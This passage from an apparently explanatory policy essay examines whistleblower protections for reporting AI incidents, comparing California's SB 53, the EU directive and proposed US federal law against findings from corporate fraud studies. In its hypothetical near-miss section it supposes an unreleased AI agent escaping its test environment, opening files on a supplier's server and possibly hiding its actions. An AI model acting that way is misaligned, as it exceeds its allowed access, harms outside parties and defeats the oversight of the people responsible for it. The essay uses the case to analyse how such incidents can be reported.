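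Sharp had detailed inside knowledge because he was the intruder. A journalist had few ways to discover this, but the FBI could trace the connection to his home because the software hiding it briefly failed. This is a good argument for sending technical allegations first to an authority that can examine the logs, provided the authority acts on the allegations.

### What studies of fraud found

The best evidence on how much insiders contribute comes from research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They took the cases from a database of shareholder lawsuits.

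Employees accounted for about 17% of the detections, compared with about 13% each for industry regulators and the media, 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In healthcare, where employees can earn a share of what the government recovers from fraud against it, they exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, but the gap suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

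Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) later tested the effect of awards more directly, using appeals court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to earn from fraud suits. When whistleblowers could expect to earn more, they filed more suits and a larger share ended in settlements, so the extra suits were not mainly frivolous.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) studied whether Dodd-Frank's whistleblower awards prevented accounting fraud. The law covered all listed companies at once, so there was no obvious comparison group. But some companies already faced similar pressure, because state pension funds owned their shares and state law rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state. Berger and Lee compared these companies with those for which the pressure was new, and estimated that Dodd-Frank reduced the likelihood of fraud by 12% to 22%.

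Protection against losing income also seems to encourage reporting. In another study, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees made more complaints about workplace safety when their states raised unemployment benefits. Safety complaints are closer to AI incident reports than complaints about false accounting are.

The findings about motives probably carry over to incidents, because in any industry employees risk their careers by speaking and companies have information that outsiders lack. The size of the effects carries over less well. Accounting fraud often lasts for years and leaves records in many departments, while an incident can be over in a weekend. Fraud is also plainly illegal, whereas a near miss may break no law. Awards also depend on penalties. SB 53 offers no award, and even if it paid 30% of its maximum penalty of $1 million, an engineer would receive only $300,000.

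Employees of AI developers may also have more to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to AIWI, it also dropped such terms from later contracts and released most former employees from them.

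### Who is protected in California

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have "reasonable cause to believe" that a catastrophic risk has resulted in a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, they may report it even if no law has been broken. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate.

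California's general whistleblower law protects every employee who reasonably believes that a company has violated a law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this includes violations of SB 53, so any employee may report that the company failed to disclose a critical safety incident or made a false statement about catastrophic risk.

Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use it, and the company must send them monthly updates on its investigation. The company must also share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter, except any whom a report accuses. The channel could bring a missed incident to the board's attention before a dispute starts. Lin and She found that strong internal controls make suspicious discovery dates less common, which suggests that internal checks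 have some value. But LawAI warns that "good faith" is a weaker test than "reasonable cause". An employee could use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

If an employee proves that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This standard helps employees because employers usually give another reason for the dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discrimination. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

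SB 53 is weaker on penalties. According to LawAI, the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, although an employee can also sue. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the statute's lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts long disputes over what employees can recover.

### The September 2025 amendments

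Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected whistleblowers among contractors, board members and all employees. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the protection to staff in safety roles, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Contractors often outnumber employees at AI companies, and developers use them to test models for dangerous behaviour, so some contractors are among the people most likely to see a near miss.

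Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly, and that developers had a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. Scott Wiener stressed that the bill protects reports about dangerous practices even when those practices are legal.

SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers, not leaks to the press, and exempts employees' reports from public-records requests. Including contractors would therefore add only a small risk to trade secrets, which weakens Gandhi's point.

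Employees covered by SB 53 can report a danger before anyone is hurt. The law uses its list of critical safety incidents to define which employees it covers, not what they may report. The San Francisco Public Press overstated the law's limits when it wrote that, apart from violations of law and predicted catastrophes, employees can report only problems that have already caused injury or death. Its comparison table makes the same mistake by listing them as unprotected before harm occurs. The main obstacle is the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need a "crystal ball" to meet it. The law requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but an engineer deciding whether to risk a career might not rely on the difference.

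### Europe and Congress

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers far more people, including employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. To be protected, whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive lists. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it.

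A provision of the AI Act added it to that list, with effect from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an encrypted online tool that lets people anonymously report suspected violations by developers of general-purpose models and exchange messages with officials.

The directive also protects people who go public, including to the press, if the authorities fail to act in time or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. California offers no explicit protection of that kind, so SB 53 would not have covered the employees who spoke to Reuters about DseWiki. However, the directive works through member states' national laws, and an engineer employed in San Francisco might not be able to use it against an American employer. Anonymity may be the only protection the AI Office can offer that person.

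Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that it does not require a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill that would also cover contractors. Neither proposal had become law by early December, and the separate bill faces the same January deadline as the House bills on incident reporting.

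### An engineer and a near miss

Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer finds that an unreleased agent left its test environment and opened files on a supplier's server. Nobody was hurt, and the company fixed the flaw. Its lawyers conclude that the company didn't have to report the incident. The engineer accepts that no law was broken but thinks the government should know, because the same agent is still running elsewhere with similar access.

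| Regime | Would it protect a report to officials? |
|---|---|
| California's general law | No, because the engineer does not believe the company violated a law |
| SB 53 | Only if the engineer has a covered safety role and reasonable cause to think the agent poses a danger on the scale of a catastrophic risk |
| New York's general law | Possibly, if the engineer works there and reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
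| EU directive | Possibly, for someone working in the EU with reasonable grounds to think that the silence defeats the purpose of the AI Act |
| SEC programme | Probably not, unless the engineer reasonably believes the company misled investors |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably, if passed, because the danger need not be catastrophic or illegal |

New York's rule is much easier to use than SB 53 because, as LawAI notes, it can cover serious harm to a single person. It also covers independent contractors, but whistleblowers are normally expected to try to tell their employer first.

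The result in California depends largely on how the engineer reads the law. If the agent had hidden its actions, the engineer might reasonably believe that the incident met SB 53's deception category and that the company had illegally failed to report it. The general law would then protect the report even if the engineer was wrong. An employee who reads the statute carefully and sees that the incident probably fell outside it has a weaker claim to protection. Even lawyers' summaries can mislead. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes SB 53 as protecting "an employee" who reports a catastrophic danger, without mentioning the restriction to covered employees.

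If the danger had passed completely, none of these laws would clearly protect the engineer, because they protect warnings about illegality or continuing danger. Yet much of the value of reporting a near miss is in what other developers could learn from it.

### How much regulators can rely on insiders

The number of people who know about an incident affects both the chance that somebody reports it and the risk to that person. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance of telling a regulator:

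| People who know | Chance that at least one reports |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 300 | Over 99% |

In the earlier example, an incident would cost a company $20 million if it became known. With a 22% chance of exposure, reporting is cheaper than hiding it only if the penalty for hiding exceeds about $73 million. At 55%, a penalty of about $16 million is enough. Real employees do not decide independently, since each may wait for a colleague to speak, and a company that fears leaks can restrict who sees the logs. That would weaken safety as well as detection, because fewer engineers could spot a problem.

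Anonymity is also hard to protect in a small group. If 12 people saw the logs, a company can often guess who complained, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not expressly bar it from trying to find out. OpenAI has run an anonymous hotline since April 2024, and its policy recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, but the company's own departments handle reports of possible violations. An employee who thinks the legal department wrongly judged an incident unreportable may not want to send the complaint there.

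False and useless reports take up officials' time. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. An AI agency would receive far fewer, but some would come from employees who had misunderstood a test or were in a dispute with a manager. Officials could screen tips by asking for the date, the systems involved and the location of the logs. An honest witness can usually provide these details without copying confidential files.

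Officials also need the skill and authority to follow up on tips. Under SB 53, companies' incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and covered employees' warnings about catastrophic risk go to the attorney general or a federal authority. LawAI says both state offices need specialist help to assess what they receive, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if no law has been broken. The two offices would also have to compare their files, because an employee's report is most useful as a check when an official can read it alongside the company's.
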